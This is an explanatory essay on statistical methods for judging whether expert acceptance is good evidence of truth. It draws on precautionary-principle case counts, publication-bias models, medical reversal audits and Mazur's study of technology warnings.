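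The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the precautionary principle, made related complaints in a commentary on the Cambridge Network website. It objected that Hansen and Tickner don't count a campaign against a harmless technology as a false positive until a regulator acts, and that "high confidence" is their subjective judgement. It also thought that calling the evidence on genetically modified crops undecided was indefensible. It mistakenly made the same complaint about MMR, which Hansen and Tickner had classed as unregulated, not undecided.

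Hansen and colleagues answered Cox in the same issue of the journal, and Hansen and Tickner returned to the question in 2013. They concede that other researchers might sort the 88 cases slightly differently, or use a broader definition that included, for example, an agency's public statement that set off needless action. They say they made their labels as transparent as possible so that others could repeat the exercise. They also say the large number of cases makes them confident in the main finding, but this does little to answer Cox's objection, because if the criterion is biased, applying it to more cases doesn't remove the bias.

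They have their own explanations for the scarcity of false positives. Some companies recruit experts to deny hazards and complain of over-regulation, so critics' lists of false positives would include many real risks. Rule-making is also so slow, especially in the United States, that regulators rarely act on a weak alarm. One would therefore expect a total of about four whether they or Cox are right.

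Part of Hansen and Tickner's conclusion holds despite the dispute. The critics' lists of false alarms included ozone depletion, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, so those lists are a bad guide to how often warnings are false. But Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", which are real dangers that nobody acted on in time. To show that, they would have had to count both kinds of error in the same set of warnings. Their false negatives come mainly from an earlier volume of case studies, all about warnings that went unheeded.

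### Bounds for undecided cases

Forensic scientists also disagree about how to count undecided verdicts. In one study, 86 handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers and wrongly attributed the samples to the same writer 114 times, for a reported error rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects that the 3,713 decisions included inconclusive ones, which were in effect counted as correct. Leaving them out raises the measured rate to 3.6%.

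Leaving the 32 undecided alarms out of the 88 cases would likewise raise the false share from 4.5% to 7.1%, or 4 out of 56 (calculated). Leaving them out assumes that they will turn out much like the decided cases, which is doubtful because a case often stays undecided when any effect is small or slow to appear. Hansen and Tickner left mobile phones undecided in 2013 largely because there was too little evidence on more than ten years of use.

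Bounds avoid this assumption. An undecided idea is still either true or false, so the historian can calculate the result twice, once assuming that all the undecided ideas are true and once assuming that all are false. If all 32 undecided alarms were real risks, the false share would stay at 4.5%, and if none were, it would be 36 out of 88, or 41% (calculated). Also counting every unregulated alarm as false raises it to 53%. If Cox persuaded us to move a hypothetical 10 of the 28 "real" risks to the undecided group, the 53% upper bound would rise to 65% and the lower bound would stay at 4.5%.

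The likelihood ratio also has bounds. The historian gets the highest ratio by counting undecided ideas as true if they were accepted and false if they were rejected, and the lowest by doing the reverse. In the next table, the historian has decided all but 14 of the 1,000 ideas.

| | Labelled true (assumed) | Labelled false (assumed) | Undecided (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8 | 8 | 4 |
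| Rejected | 8 | 962 | 10 |

At one extreme, 12 of 20 true ideas and 8 of 980 false ones gain acceptance, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 74. At the other, 8 of 26 true ideas and 12 of 974 false ones gain acceptance, and the ratio is about 25 (all calculated). The correct value, 49, lies between them. Fourteen disputed ideas can create this much uncertainty because true ideas and accepted ideas are both rare.

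The bounds are valid only if the decided verdicts are right. If the judges follow the experts and never mark a case as undecided, the upper and lower bounds meet at a single wrong answer, such as 91.

### Blind judges and unobserved truth

Not telling the judges whether an idea was accepted keeps acceptance from influencing their verdict directly, but only when the idea is too obscure for them to recognise. It also works only if acceptance has not shaped the evidence. Accepted ideas attract money and further studies, so a true idea that experts rejected may have so little evidence behind it that the judges call it false as well.

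Even when blinding succeeds, judges still make ordinary mistakes, which lower the likelihood ratio. In the example where one verdict in ten is wrong, it falls to 7.6. The historian can correct for this by measuring the judges' error rates on ideas that instruments have already settled. If the judges mislabel 10% of true ideas and 10% of false ones, the historian can work back to the correct ratio of 49. But a small error in the estimated rates can change the result a lot. A historian who put the error rate for false ideas at 10.5% instead of 10% would get a ratio of about 70 (calculated).

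Statisticians have a method for cases where nobody knows the truth about any individual. Hui and Walter published it in 1980 for pairs of diagnostic tests, neither of them perfect. For fringe ideas, the two tests could be acceptance by experts and the verdict of a blind panel. Let *s* be the share of true ideas that the panel labels true, and *f* the share of false ideas that it labels true. In a group of ideas with base rate *p*:

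**share accepted = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b***

**share labelled true = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f***

**share both accepted and labelled true = *p* × *a* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *b* × *f***

The historian can count all three shares without knowing which ideas are true. One group gives three equations with five unknowns. A second group with a different base rate adds three equations but only one unknown, its own base rate, which makes six equations for six unknowns. The historian can then solve for *a* and *b*, provided the panel labels true ideas true more often than false ones. (Without that condition, the equations have a mirror-image solution in which true and false change places.)

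The method assumes that *a*, *b*, *s* and *f* are the same in both groups. This is false for the invented ideas with and without published data, whose likelihood ratios were 9.1 and 72. The method also assumes that the panel and the experts make their mistakes independently, which is in doubt. If the panel copied the experts, the two would always agree, and the equations would imply that both are infallible. Statisticians can add a term for shared mistakes, but that leaves more unknowns than equations, so they need further data or another assumption.

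### Ideas that were right only in part

All these methods treat an idea as either true or false. According to a US National Academies text, regulators' problems are seldom so clear-cut. A simple analysis may class substances as carcinogenic or not, when carcinogenicity is often a matter of degree. Acid rain is a similar case. By 1996 a US research programme had found damage in some highly sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states, but most forest ecosystems were not known to have suffered. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk, but someone judging the claim that it was damaging forests in general might reasonably have called that claim false.

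The simplest remedy is to divide the idea into separate claims, each in the wording its supporters used when experts dismissed it, and to state how large an effect would make each claim true. The Department of Agriculture was right that corn blight would return in 1971 but wrong about how much damage it would do. Saccharin's critics were right that it causes cancer in rats, which is a separate claim from whether it does so in people. The historian must also check that the experts accepted the same claim that the judges are assessing. Otherwise, a dramatic claim that failed may be counted as true because a more modest one succeeded.

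A warning that something might happen can be right even if it never happens. Swine flu did not return in the winter of 1976–77, but this refutes only a forecast that it would. Hansen and Tickner say that even with hindsight the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong. A single outcome can't show whether the risk was 2% or 20%, so the historian would have to group many such warnings and count how often the harm occurred.

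If an idea can't be divided, the historian can count it as true, count it as false or give it half a point. The next table is for a case in which 4 of the 10 false accepted ideas and 20 of the 970 false rejected ideas were partly right.

| Partly right ideas count as | Likelihood ratio (calculated) | Share of accepted ideas that are true (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| False | 49 | 50% |
| Half true | 45 | 60% |
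| True | 51 | 70% |
| True if accepted, false if rejected | 95 | 70% |

With these numbers, the choice of rule hardly affects the ratio if the historian applies it to every idea, although it does change the share of accepted ideas that count as true. The ratio nearly doubles if only the accepted ideas get the benefit of the doubt. Historians can easily make this mistake, because people look for the grain of truth in a successful idea and seldom look for one in a forgotten idea.

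## How much does acceptance tell about scientific hypotheses?

In a mathematical model, the modeller knows whether each claim is true because that is set at the start. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) used such a model in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* to calculate how often scientists who rely on published experiments would accept true and false claims. They call a claim "canonized" when researchers take it for granted and textbooks present it without alternatives. A true claim is canonized with probability *a* and a false one with probability *b*, so the model implies a likelihood ratio of *a*/*b*, although the paper does not calculate it.

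### From single tests to accepted facts

Researchers in the model test one claim repeatedly. A test of a false claim comes out positive with probability α, and a test of a true claim comes out negative with probability β. These are the error rates of one experiment, whereas *a* and *b* describe what the whole community eventually decides. Positive results are published with probability ρ₁ and negative ones with probability ρ₀. Usually ρ₀ is lower, because researchers often don't submit negative results and journals prefer positive ones.

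The share of published tests that are positive is therefore

**for a true claim: ω(T) = (1 − β)ρ₁ / [(1 − β)ρ₁ + βρ₀]**

**for a false claim: ω(F) = αρ₁ / [αρ₁ + (1 − α)ρ₀]**

Only the ratio of ρ₀ to ρ₁ matters, so Nissen and colleagues set ρ₁ to 1.

Readers see only what is published. They know α and β and apply Bayes' rule correctly, except that they assume every result was published. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so each published result moves belief by a fixed step:

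**up, after a positive result: d₁ = ln[(1 − β) / α]**

**down, after a negative result: d₀ = ln[β / (1 − α)]**

Belief moves up and down in these steps until it crosses one of two thresholds. The community accepts the claim as fact above the upper threshold and discards it below the lower one, and testing stops in either case.

Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.2, both conventional values. A positive result then multiplies the readers' odds by 16, and a negative result divides them by 4.75. If readers start at 50%, accept a hypothesis at 99.9% and reject it at 0.1%, they will accept it after three positive results in a row or reject it after five negative results in a row (all calculated).

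### The likelihood ratio that the model implies

If journals publish every result, the readers' odds are correct. These odds start at 1 to 1 and must exceed 999 to 1 for acceptance, so any sequence of results that leads to acceptance is at least 999 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. The same is true of all such sequences combined, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of at least about 1,000 (calculated).

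If journals publish only a tenth of the negative results, positive results make up 34% of the published tests of a false claim, instead of 5%. The average step for a false claim is then 0.34 × 2.77 − 0.66 × 1.56, or about −0.06 (all calculated). Belief in a false claim then tends to fall only very slightly, and chance mostly determines which threshold it reaches.

The statistician Abraham Wald devised an approximation for this kind of process, which for a starting belief of 50% gives

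**b ≈ 1 / (1 + 999^h)**

where *h* is the non-zero solution of ω(F) × e^(*h*d₁) + (1 − ω(F)) × e^(*h*d₀) = 1. With every result published, *h* is 1 and *b* is 0.1%. With a tenth of the negatives published, *h* is about 0.03 and *b* is about 45%. Nearly all true claims gain acceptance, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.2 (all calculated).

Wald's approximation assumes that belief lands exactly on a threshold, but belief usually overshoots it. Three positive results, for example, take the odds to 4,096 to 1. The figures in the next table account for the overshoot by summing over the possible sequences of results. In every row, *a* is above 99.9%.

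| Negative results published (assumed) | *b* (calculated) | Likelihood ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02% | about 4,600 |
| Half | 0.23% | about 430 |
| A fifth | 5.8% | about 17 |
| A tenth | 43% | about 2.3 |
| A twentieth | 91% | about 1.1 |

The same community running the same experiments can thus have a likelihood ratio in the thousands or one close to 1, depending on how many of its negative results are published. If fewer than about 9% of them are (calculated), further research makes a false claim more credible, on average, with each new publication.

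The real publication rate is hard to measure because unpublished results are hard to find. Nissen and colleagues' best evidence is a 2008 analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the FDA. Of 38 positive studies, 37 were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative ones were published as negative. Negative studies were therefore published as such at about 13% of the rate of positive ones, which in the model gives a likelihood ratio of about 4 (both calculated). This ratio is too high, because another five negative studies were published as positive. Antidepressant trials may not be typical of science, but it is worrying that the one field with good records falls in the part of the table where acceptance is weak evidence.

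### P-hacking, stricter standards and late negatives

Researchers can also raise the false-positive rate without readers knowing. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting one that gives a statistically significant result. Nissen and colleagues model this and similar practices by letting the actual α exceed the nominal α that readers use. They found that such practices greatly increase the acceptance of false claims. If the nominal rate is 5% and the actual rate is 25%, some false claims gain acceptance even when journals publish everything. With the other settings as before, *b* is about 13% and the likelihood ratio falls from about 4,600 to about 8 (both calculated).

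Demanding more evidence does not reliably keep false claims from being accepted. When α is known to be 25% and journals publish less than about 30% of negative results, a higher standard of evidence makes false claims more likely to gain acceptance. A higher standard reduces the role of chance, but if published results tend to point the wrong way, the community depends on chance to reject a false claim. Under a lax standard, a few early negative results may be enough to reject it, while under a strict one the claim remains under consideration long enough for biased publications to accumulate.

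A change in what journal editors find interesting helps much more. Once most researchers believe a claim, a well-designed study that contradicts it is surprising and may become easier to publish. Something like this seems to have happened to a hypothesis in evolutionary ecology that links bodily symmetry to attractiveness and mating success. The first papers all reported strong associations, and a growing proportion of the later ones found none.

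Nissen and colleagues model this by letting the publication rate for negative results rise in a straight line, from a baseline when belief is zero to 100% when belief is complete. This rise markedly reduces the acceptance of false claims but does not eliminate it. With a baseline of 10%, the likelihood ratio in the example rises from about 2.3 to several hundred (calculated). For judging an accepted claim, it therefore matters more whether a failed test could have been published in the last few years before acceptance than how many negative results went unpublished early on.

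### Why fringe ideas fit the model less well

A starting belief of 50% is reasonable for a new hypothesis that nobody has strong views about, but a fringe idea starts much closer to rejection. If experts give it a 2% chance, the base rate in the invented population, two negative results at the start are enough for them to reject it. When all results are published, about 4% of true ideas are rejected this way (calculated), compared with fewer than 0.1% when belief starts at 50%. Nissen and colleagues mention this exception to their finding that true claims are nearly always accepted.

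Low initial confidence in an idea does not protect the community from accepting false ideas if negative results go unpublished. If a tenth of negative results are published and the community starts out 2% confident, *b* is about 18% and the likelihood ratio is between 5 and 6. If 2% of such ideas are true, only about one in ten accepted ideas is true, although readers are at least 99.9% sure of each one (all calculated).

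The model also assumes that publication bias favors results supporting a claim. For an idea that most experts dismiss, the reverse is at least as plausible, since editors and referees may treat a supportive result as a mistake. If supportive results appeared less than about 14% as often as unsupportive ones, each publication would on average lower belief even in a true idea (calculated). Both *a* and *b* would then be small, and the model could no longer be used to show that truth is enough for acceptance.

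Rejection is also permanent in the model, because nobody tests a discarded claim again. Under that rule, the early failures to detect magnetoreception would probably have prevented Wiltschko and Merkel's experiment. Many other fringe ideas are never tested at all.

Nissen and colleagues limit their model to "small-scale facts of modest import", which one or two dozen studies might settle. They think the process would not operate for human-caused climate change or for smoking as a cause of cancer, where the research is enormous and well-funded opponents have had strong reasons to expose mistakes. They also note that researchers may abandon false claims without rejecting them, and that a false claim accepted as fact eventually conflicts with other facts, which forces the field to re-examine it. Each of these factors would make *b* lower than in the model.

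### Vickers's case for near-total consensus

*Identifying Future-Proof Science* is about large facts of that sort. In it, Vickers argues that claims meeting his 95% test will last as long as science does. He wants people to rely entirely on the state of expert opinion, without trying to assess the evidence themselves. In his article for Durham University, he explains that there is too much evidence for any one person to work through, and that a scientific community reaches such agreement only after accumulating a huge amount of evidence.

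Vickers's best argument concerns claims that scientists agreed on before anyone could observe what the claims described. Chemists had settled on a hexagonal ring for benzene, and biologists on a double helix for DNA, before microscopes could show either. He says that whenever scientists reached a solid consensus before they had the instruments to check it, later observations confirmed it. This evidence covers only claims that instruments can check, but he has to extend the result to claims about things that people may never observe.

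Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, is sympathetic but finds Vickers's explanation incomplete. Vickers argues that science rewards criticism, so if doubt were still reasonable, well over 5% of specialists would express it. But he grants that pressures to conform may be stronger now than in the 1960s, so scientists may agree because their colleagues do. Alai reports that Vickers gives up on a full explanation and relies on the historical record. Alai objects that if a 95% consensus could form for social reasons, the past success of such consensuses would be a poor guide to their future success.

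The strength of that record depends on how many claims have met the test. Alai says Vickers lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met it long ago. If these were a random sample of such claims, 30 successes and no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take around 300 successes (both calculated). But the 30 are examples rather than a random sample, and a list of claims that have lasted has the same weakness as other lists made with hindsight. Vickers's wider statement, that no claim meeting the test has ever been overturned, covers far more cases, but he would need to count them to provide a figure for *b*.

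Vindicated fringe ideas are potential counterexamples, because the experts who dismissed them may have been almost unanimous that they were false. According to Alai, Vickers answers that every widely accepted claim that was later rejected was still disputed by at least about 6% of specialists. Such a small margin is hard to establish for communities that nobody polled. Even today it can be hard to tell whether a claim meets the threshold. Alai notes that whether more or less than 5% of scientists doubt that humans are causing global warming depends on which scientists one counts.

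Alai argues that scientists can have good reason to agree when a theory makes a risky prediction that succeeds. For example, Adams and Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravitation to predict Neptune's position and missed by about 1 degree. Alai puts the chance of a false theory doing so well at 2 in 360, or 1 in 180, and concludes that the theory had a 179 in 180 chance of being true.

This step confuses the chance that a false theory succeeds with the chance that a successful theory is false. If a true theory was certain to succeed, the first chance gives a likelihood ratio of 180. Success would then raise a theory's probability from 1 in 100 to about 65%, not 99.4% (both calculated). Alai anticipates a version of this objection and replies that scientists do not choose theories at random but have reliable ways of finding true ones. If so, the base rate is high and his conclusion is roughly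 right, but one cannot assume a high base rate for fringe ideas.

### Audits of established medical practice

Medicine has better records, because doctors often adopt a treatment first and run a large trial of it later. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed all 2,044 original articles that one leading journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested an established practice. The practice proved no better than a lesser therapy in 146 articles (40.2%), a result they call a medical reversal, and better than a lesser standard in 138 (38.0%), a result they call a reaffirmation. The remaining 79 (calculated) were inconclusive.

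Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to 3,017 randomized trials. They also looked for a systematic review of each apparent reversal and dropped 19 that a review contradicted. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, did the same for three cancer journals.

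| Audit | Years covered | Tests of established practice | Reversals (measured) | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 2001–2010 | 363 (measured) | 146 | 40% (measured) |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 2003–2017 | 1,644 (calculated) | 396 | 24% (calculated) |
| Haslam and colleagues | 2009–2018 | 495 (measured) | 64 | 13% (calculated) |

Haslam and colleagues put the reversal rate at 4% and conclude that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them. But that is 4% of all 1,542 trials in their sample, two-thirds of which tested new treatments and so could not have found reversals. The share of established practices that failed is about three times as high. Those that failed had been in use for a median of at least 9 years before the trial that reversed them.

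None of the three percentages is the share of all established practices that don't work. Researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and nobody runs a trial of setting a broken leg. Leading journals may also prefer trials that overturn a practice. Both tendencies would make the share of reversals too high. The fall from 40% to 13% probably reflects differences between journals and specialties at least as much as any improvement in medicine.

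Some of the reversals are also uncertain. A trial counts as negative if it fails to show a benefit, even if it doesn't rule one out. One trial on the list of 396 compared breast cancer deaths among women offered annual mammograms from about age 40 and women given usual care. The relative risk was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.04, so the data were compatible with both a one-third reduction in deaths and no reduction. Another trial gave the sleeping pill zopiclone to only 16 people and a placebo to 12. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. For the other 187, reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. Counting only the confirmed reversals would lower the share reversed from 24% to 13% (calculated).

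Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, studied published conclusions instead of practices. They collected 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis in adults from articles published from 1945 to 1999 and assessed them in 2000. By then, 285 (60%) were still considered true, 91 (19%) were obsolete and 98 (21%) were considered false. They estimated the half-life of truth at 45 years. Their sample is the closest of the four to a cohort, because it includes conclusions whether or not anyone later retested them. But publication is a much weaker form of acceptance than consensus, and whether a conclusion is "still considered true" partly reflects current opinion.

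### Working back from accepted ideas to the ratio

Like Alexander's count of failed paradigms, all of these records start from accepted claims and leave out rejected ones, so they give neither *a* nor *b*. What they can suggest is the share of accepted ideas that are true. Rearranging Bayes' rule turns that share into a likelihood ratio, provided one is willing to assume a base rate:

**likelihood ratio = odds that an accepted idea is true / odds before acceptance**

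With a base rate of 1 in 100, the odds before acceptance are 1 to 99. If 95% of accepted ideas are true, the odds after acceptance are 19 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 19 × 99, or about 1,900. If 60% are true, the odds after acceptance are 1.5 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 99, or about 150.

| Share of accepted ideas that are true (assumed) | Ratio at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 (calculated) | 1 in 100 (calculated) | 1 in 10 (calculated) | 1 in 2 (calculated) |
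|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 19,000 | about 1,900 | 171 | 19 |
| 60% | about 1,500 | about 150 | 13.5 | 1.5 |

The 95% in the table is an assumed share of accepted ideas that are true, whereas Vickers's 95% is a share of scientists. The 60% is close to what Poynard and colleagues found, and to the 217 out of 363 practices that Prasad and colleagues did not find reversed. If all 79 of the inconclusive tests in Prasad's study concerned useless practices, the share of useful practices would fall to 38%, and the ratio at a base rate of 1 in 100 would be about 61 instead of about 147 (all calculated).

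Uncertainty about the base rate matters much more than uncertainty about the audits. Raising the share of adopted treatments that work from 60% to 95% multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 13, while lowering the base rate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies it by 999. A base rate of 1 in 100 is hard to defend for medical treatments. Prasad and colleagues found 981 articles on new practices, and in 756 of them (77%, calculated) the new practice beat the standard of care. Publication bias must inflate that share, but the result suggests that treatments reaching a major trial have far better prospects than typical fringe ideas. If half of such treatments work, and 60% of the ones doctors adopt work, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5.

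The ratio of 150 therefore combines a share of true ideas taken from ordinary medicine with an imagined base rate for fringe ideas. Few of the audited practices were ever fringe, although the list of 396 reversals includes acupuncture. Once-fringe ideas that gain acceptance may be true less often than ordinary accepted claims, because a smaller share of fringe ideas was true to begin with. They may also be true more often, if experts demanded stronger evidence before changing their minds.

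In the model, the first effect could be large. With a tenth of negative results published, about 70% of accepted claims are true if the starting belief in them was 50%, but only about 10% are true if it was 2% (both calculated, taking the starting belief as the base rate). Someone who applied the 70% figure to ideas that started at 2% would infer a likelihood ratio of about 110, but the model's ratio for those ideas is between 5 and 6. To avoid this mistake, an auditor would have to find the accepted claims that most experts had once dismissed and work out separately how many were true.

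## How often were warnings of harm from technology right?

The medical audits started from practices that doctors had already adopted. Warnings of harm are a better starting point because Edward Lawless and his team listed public alarms about technology before anyone could judge most of them. Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977) contains more than 40 case studies of alarms that had made major news. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Mazur worked out which of the health warnings had been right.

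### Lawless's list and Mazur's verdicts

Lawless intended his cases as a representative sample of the technical worries then in the news. A typical case runs to ten pages and covers the background, the events that raised the alarm, the people involved and how governments or companies responded. Mazur, an engineer and sociologist, dropped the cases that involved no serious threat to human health, such as corn leaf blight and a dispute over whether an antique statue was genuine. That left 31 warnings from 1948 to 1971, on subjects including food additives, medicines, pesticides, radiation and military projects.

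The list is close to a cohort, but some outcomes were clear long before 1977. Smog in Donora, Pennsylvania, had killed about 20 people in 1948. Thalidomide, a tranquilliser, had caused severe birth defects in Europe before it became a scandal in the United States. Warnings in such cases are partly reports of harm that has already happened, so they are very likely to prove true.

Mazur judged whether each of the 31 warnings was true by the standards of his own day, not whether it had been wise when it was made. He relied on scientific and government literature and interviews with experts, and generally accepted the recent positions of authoritative bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences. He did not treat a case as undecided just because some experts dissented, since he thought a determined searcher could find an expert to defend virtually any of the warnings.

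He judged 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) valid, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review from the organisation whose press published the book. If the 31 were a random sample of similar alarms, the 95% confidence interval would run from 41% to 74% (share and interval calculated from his counts).

Thalidomide was a true alarm, while a scare about cranberries treated with a supposedly carcinogenic weedkiller was a false one. *Looking Back* (Mazur, 2000) explains why x-rays were harder to judge. Shoe shops in the 1940s used x-ray machines to check the fit, and in 1956 a National Academy committee warned that needless x-rays could cause genetic damage. By 1985, researchers had found no statistically significant excess of genetic defects among the children of atomic bomb survivors. They had found hundreds of extra cancers among the survivors themselves, but could be confident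 of the link only at doses above 10 rem. The average American received about 0.04 rem a year from diagnostic x-rays.

That exposure would eventually kill about 600,000 of the 270 million Americans then alive if cancer risk is proportional to dose down to zero, but nobody if there is a threshold of 1 rem or more. Mazur still counted the warnings against unnecessary x-rays as valid, because authorities agree almost unanimously that people should avoid exposure that brings no benefit. That verdict rests on accepted policy, so it isn't independent evidence that the policy was right. Three of the 31 warnings were about x-rays (from shoe-fitting machines, medical equipment and faulty televisions). If all three are among the 18 he counted as valid, treating them as undecided means the share of warnings that were right could be anywhere from 48% to 58% (calculated).

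The warning that cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, caused cancer was a false alarm that persuaded a regulator. Mazur and Jacobson (1999), in *Looking Back*, trace the panic to a television interview in October 1969, in which an FDA scientist described deformed chicken embryos. Later that month the government announced a ban on cyclamate in ordinary food and drink, because 8 of 80 rats had developed bladder tumours on large doses of it mixed with saccharin. By 1982, some twenty further feeding studies had found no cancer, and two attempts to repeat the original result had failed. The National Academy concluded in 1985 that cyclamate was not carcinogenic, although it wanted more research on whether cyclamate might promote the effects of other carcinogens.

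The United States still banned cyclamate in 1999, when more than 50 countries allowed it. As researchers cleared it of one harm, new suspicions arose, including shrunken testicles in animals and high blood pressure. Even if one of these had proved real, the original warning about cancer and birth defects would still have been false.

Verdicts can also go out of date. *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur, 2001) relied mainly on a 1993 National Research Council review of fluoride in drinking water. More than 50 epidemiological studies had given no credible evidence that fluoride causes cancer in people, though it did mottle some people's teeth. Mazur still thought the US Public Health Service had been reckless to recommend fluoridation nationwide in 1950, halfway through its own ten-year trial. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that fluoride above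 1.5 milligrams per litre, about twice the level recommended for American tap water, is associated with lower IQ in children. A historian who had recorded "fluoride in water is harmless" as settled would now have to reconsider it, although the 2024 finding doesn't support the earlier fears about cancer.

### What a warning's source and publicity revealed

Mazur looked for signs, visible at the outset, that distinguish true warnings from false ones, and the clearest was the warning's source. For each case, he identified who had informed the journalist who first reported the hazard. He counted a source as reputable if the warning came from professional scientists at recognised research institutions who had published in recognised journals. Warnings from ordinary research of this kind were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen campaigners.

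To illustrate how much such a difference could matter, suppose that 16 of the 31 warnings came from reputable sources (ordinary research), and that 13 of those 16 (81%) were true, compared with 5 of the other 15 (33%). Reputable sources would then account for 72% of the 18 true warnings and 23% of the 13 false ones, so the likelihood ratio for a reputable source would be about 3.1. With so few cases, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 9 (all calculated).

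Some of this advantage may come from Mazur's method. He classified the sources by institutional standing, then relied on institutions of similar standing to judge whether the warnings were true. Both of the mistakes the scientific establishment could make about a hazard would raise the ratio. If it wrongly accepted the hazard, its own early warning would count as a true one from a reputable source, and if it wrongly dismissed the hazard, a campaigner's correct warning would count as false.

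Mazur also expected warnings that grew out of a popular social issue to be false more often. Resources reports that warnings were indeed more likely to be true when they appeared in isolation than when the news was already full of other health threats. This may be because public worry about one chemical leads journalists and campaigners to publicise weaker evidence about the next.

Warnings that sources or journalists made unusual efforts to promote were no more or less likely to be valid than warnings with routine coverage, though he had expected them to be false more often. By Bayes' rule, heavy promotion must have been about equally common among true and false warnings, so its likelihood ratio is near 1. Hearing a great deal about a hazard therefore gives no more reason to believe in it than reading a single short report.

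A sample of 31 can't establish that the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, however. If 9 of the 18 true warnings and 6 of the 13 false ones were heavily promoted (assumed), the ratio would be about 1.1, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.3 (calculated). Heavy promotion could therefore be moderate evidence that a warning is true or that it is false, and Mazur would probably not have detected either effect.

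These signs settle little in a single case, as Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) shows. Carson had some scientific training, but she wrote as a journalist and citizen and did not work as a research scientist. Her readers also still remembered the cranberries and thalidomide. Both signs put Mazur's odds against her warning, yet it was arguably the most important one in the rise of the environmental movement.

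### Why 18 of 31 is not a base rate

All 31 warnings had become public controversies before Lawless chose them. Most worries about technology never do. A chemist may mention a possible hazard in a journal that no reporter reads, or a worker may complain to a manager who ignores the complaint. A base rate for warnings in general would have to include all of these, and nobody has listed them.

Given an assumption about the press, Mazur's figures limit what the base rate can be. The odds that a warning on the list was true are 18 to 13, which must equal the odds for warnings in general multiplied by the likelihood ratio for becoming a public controversy.

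| Base rate for all warnings (assumed) | Likelihood ratio for becoming a controversy (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 137 |
| 5% | about 26 |
| 30% | 3.2 |
| 58% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.35 |

Every row is compatible with 18 true warnings out of 31. The finding about publicity does not favour the row with a ratio of 1, because it compares heavily promoted alarms only with other alarms that had also made the news, not with warnings that journalists never reported. According to a review in *Choice*, which the publisher of Mazur's book quotes, no comparable study exists of warnings that people neither hyped nor heeded and that later proved true.

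The figures also don't give *a* or *b*, because a public controversy is not the same as acceptance. Calculating these rates would require knowing how many of the 18 true warnings, and how many of the 13 false ones, came to convince most relevant experts or regulators. If acceptance means regulatory action, cyclamate would count towards *b*, but fluoridation, which Hansen and Tickner list among their unregulated alarms, would not.

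### Warnings that prevent the harm

A scientific hypothesis is equally true whether or not anyone believes it, but a warning can change the outcome it describes. If people heed it and remove the danger, the harm never happens, and the warning may look like a false alarm. Whether the warning was right therefore depends on what would have happened if nobody had acted.

Counting prevented harms as false alarms can erase the evidence that acceptance provides. Suppose that 40 of 100 warnings are true, and that governments heed 30 of the true ones and 15 of the false ones. Then *a*, the share of true warnings heeded, is 75%, *b*, the share of false warnings heeded, is 25%, and the likelihood ratio is 3. Now suppose that action prevents the harm in 20 of the 30 true cases, and a careless historian labels these warnings false because nothing happened. The historian then has 20 warnings labelled true,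 10 of them heeded, and 80 labelled false, 35 of them heeded, so the apparent ratio is about 1.1. If action had prevented the harm in all 30 cases, the apparent ratio would be zero, because every heeded warning would be labelled false.

The opposite mistake is to assume that every heeded warning prevented a real harm. This would count all 45 heeded warnings as true, including the 15 false ones, and make the ratio infinite, as always happens when warnings are judged true just because they were accepted.

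When one country acts on a warning, countries that did not act can show what would have happened otherwise. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve thalidomide despite heavy pressure, and Americans largely escaped the birth defects. A historian with only American records might have thought her overcautious, but European records show the birth defects that approval would have caused.

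No such comparison was possible for damage to the ozone layer, because every country shares the same atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in aerosol cans and refrigerators, would destroy stratospheric ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, two years before governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Measurements therefore confirmed the start of the harm before the main remedy took effect. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing and about two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. That figure depends on a model, but scientists could test the model's chemistry against the damage already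 observed.

The Year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Some countries that had prepared much less also had few failures, which suggests much of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries often relied less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere.

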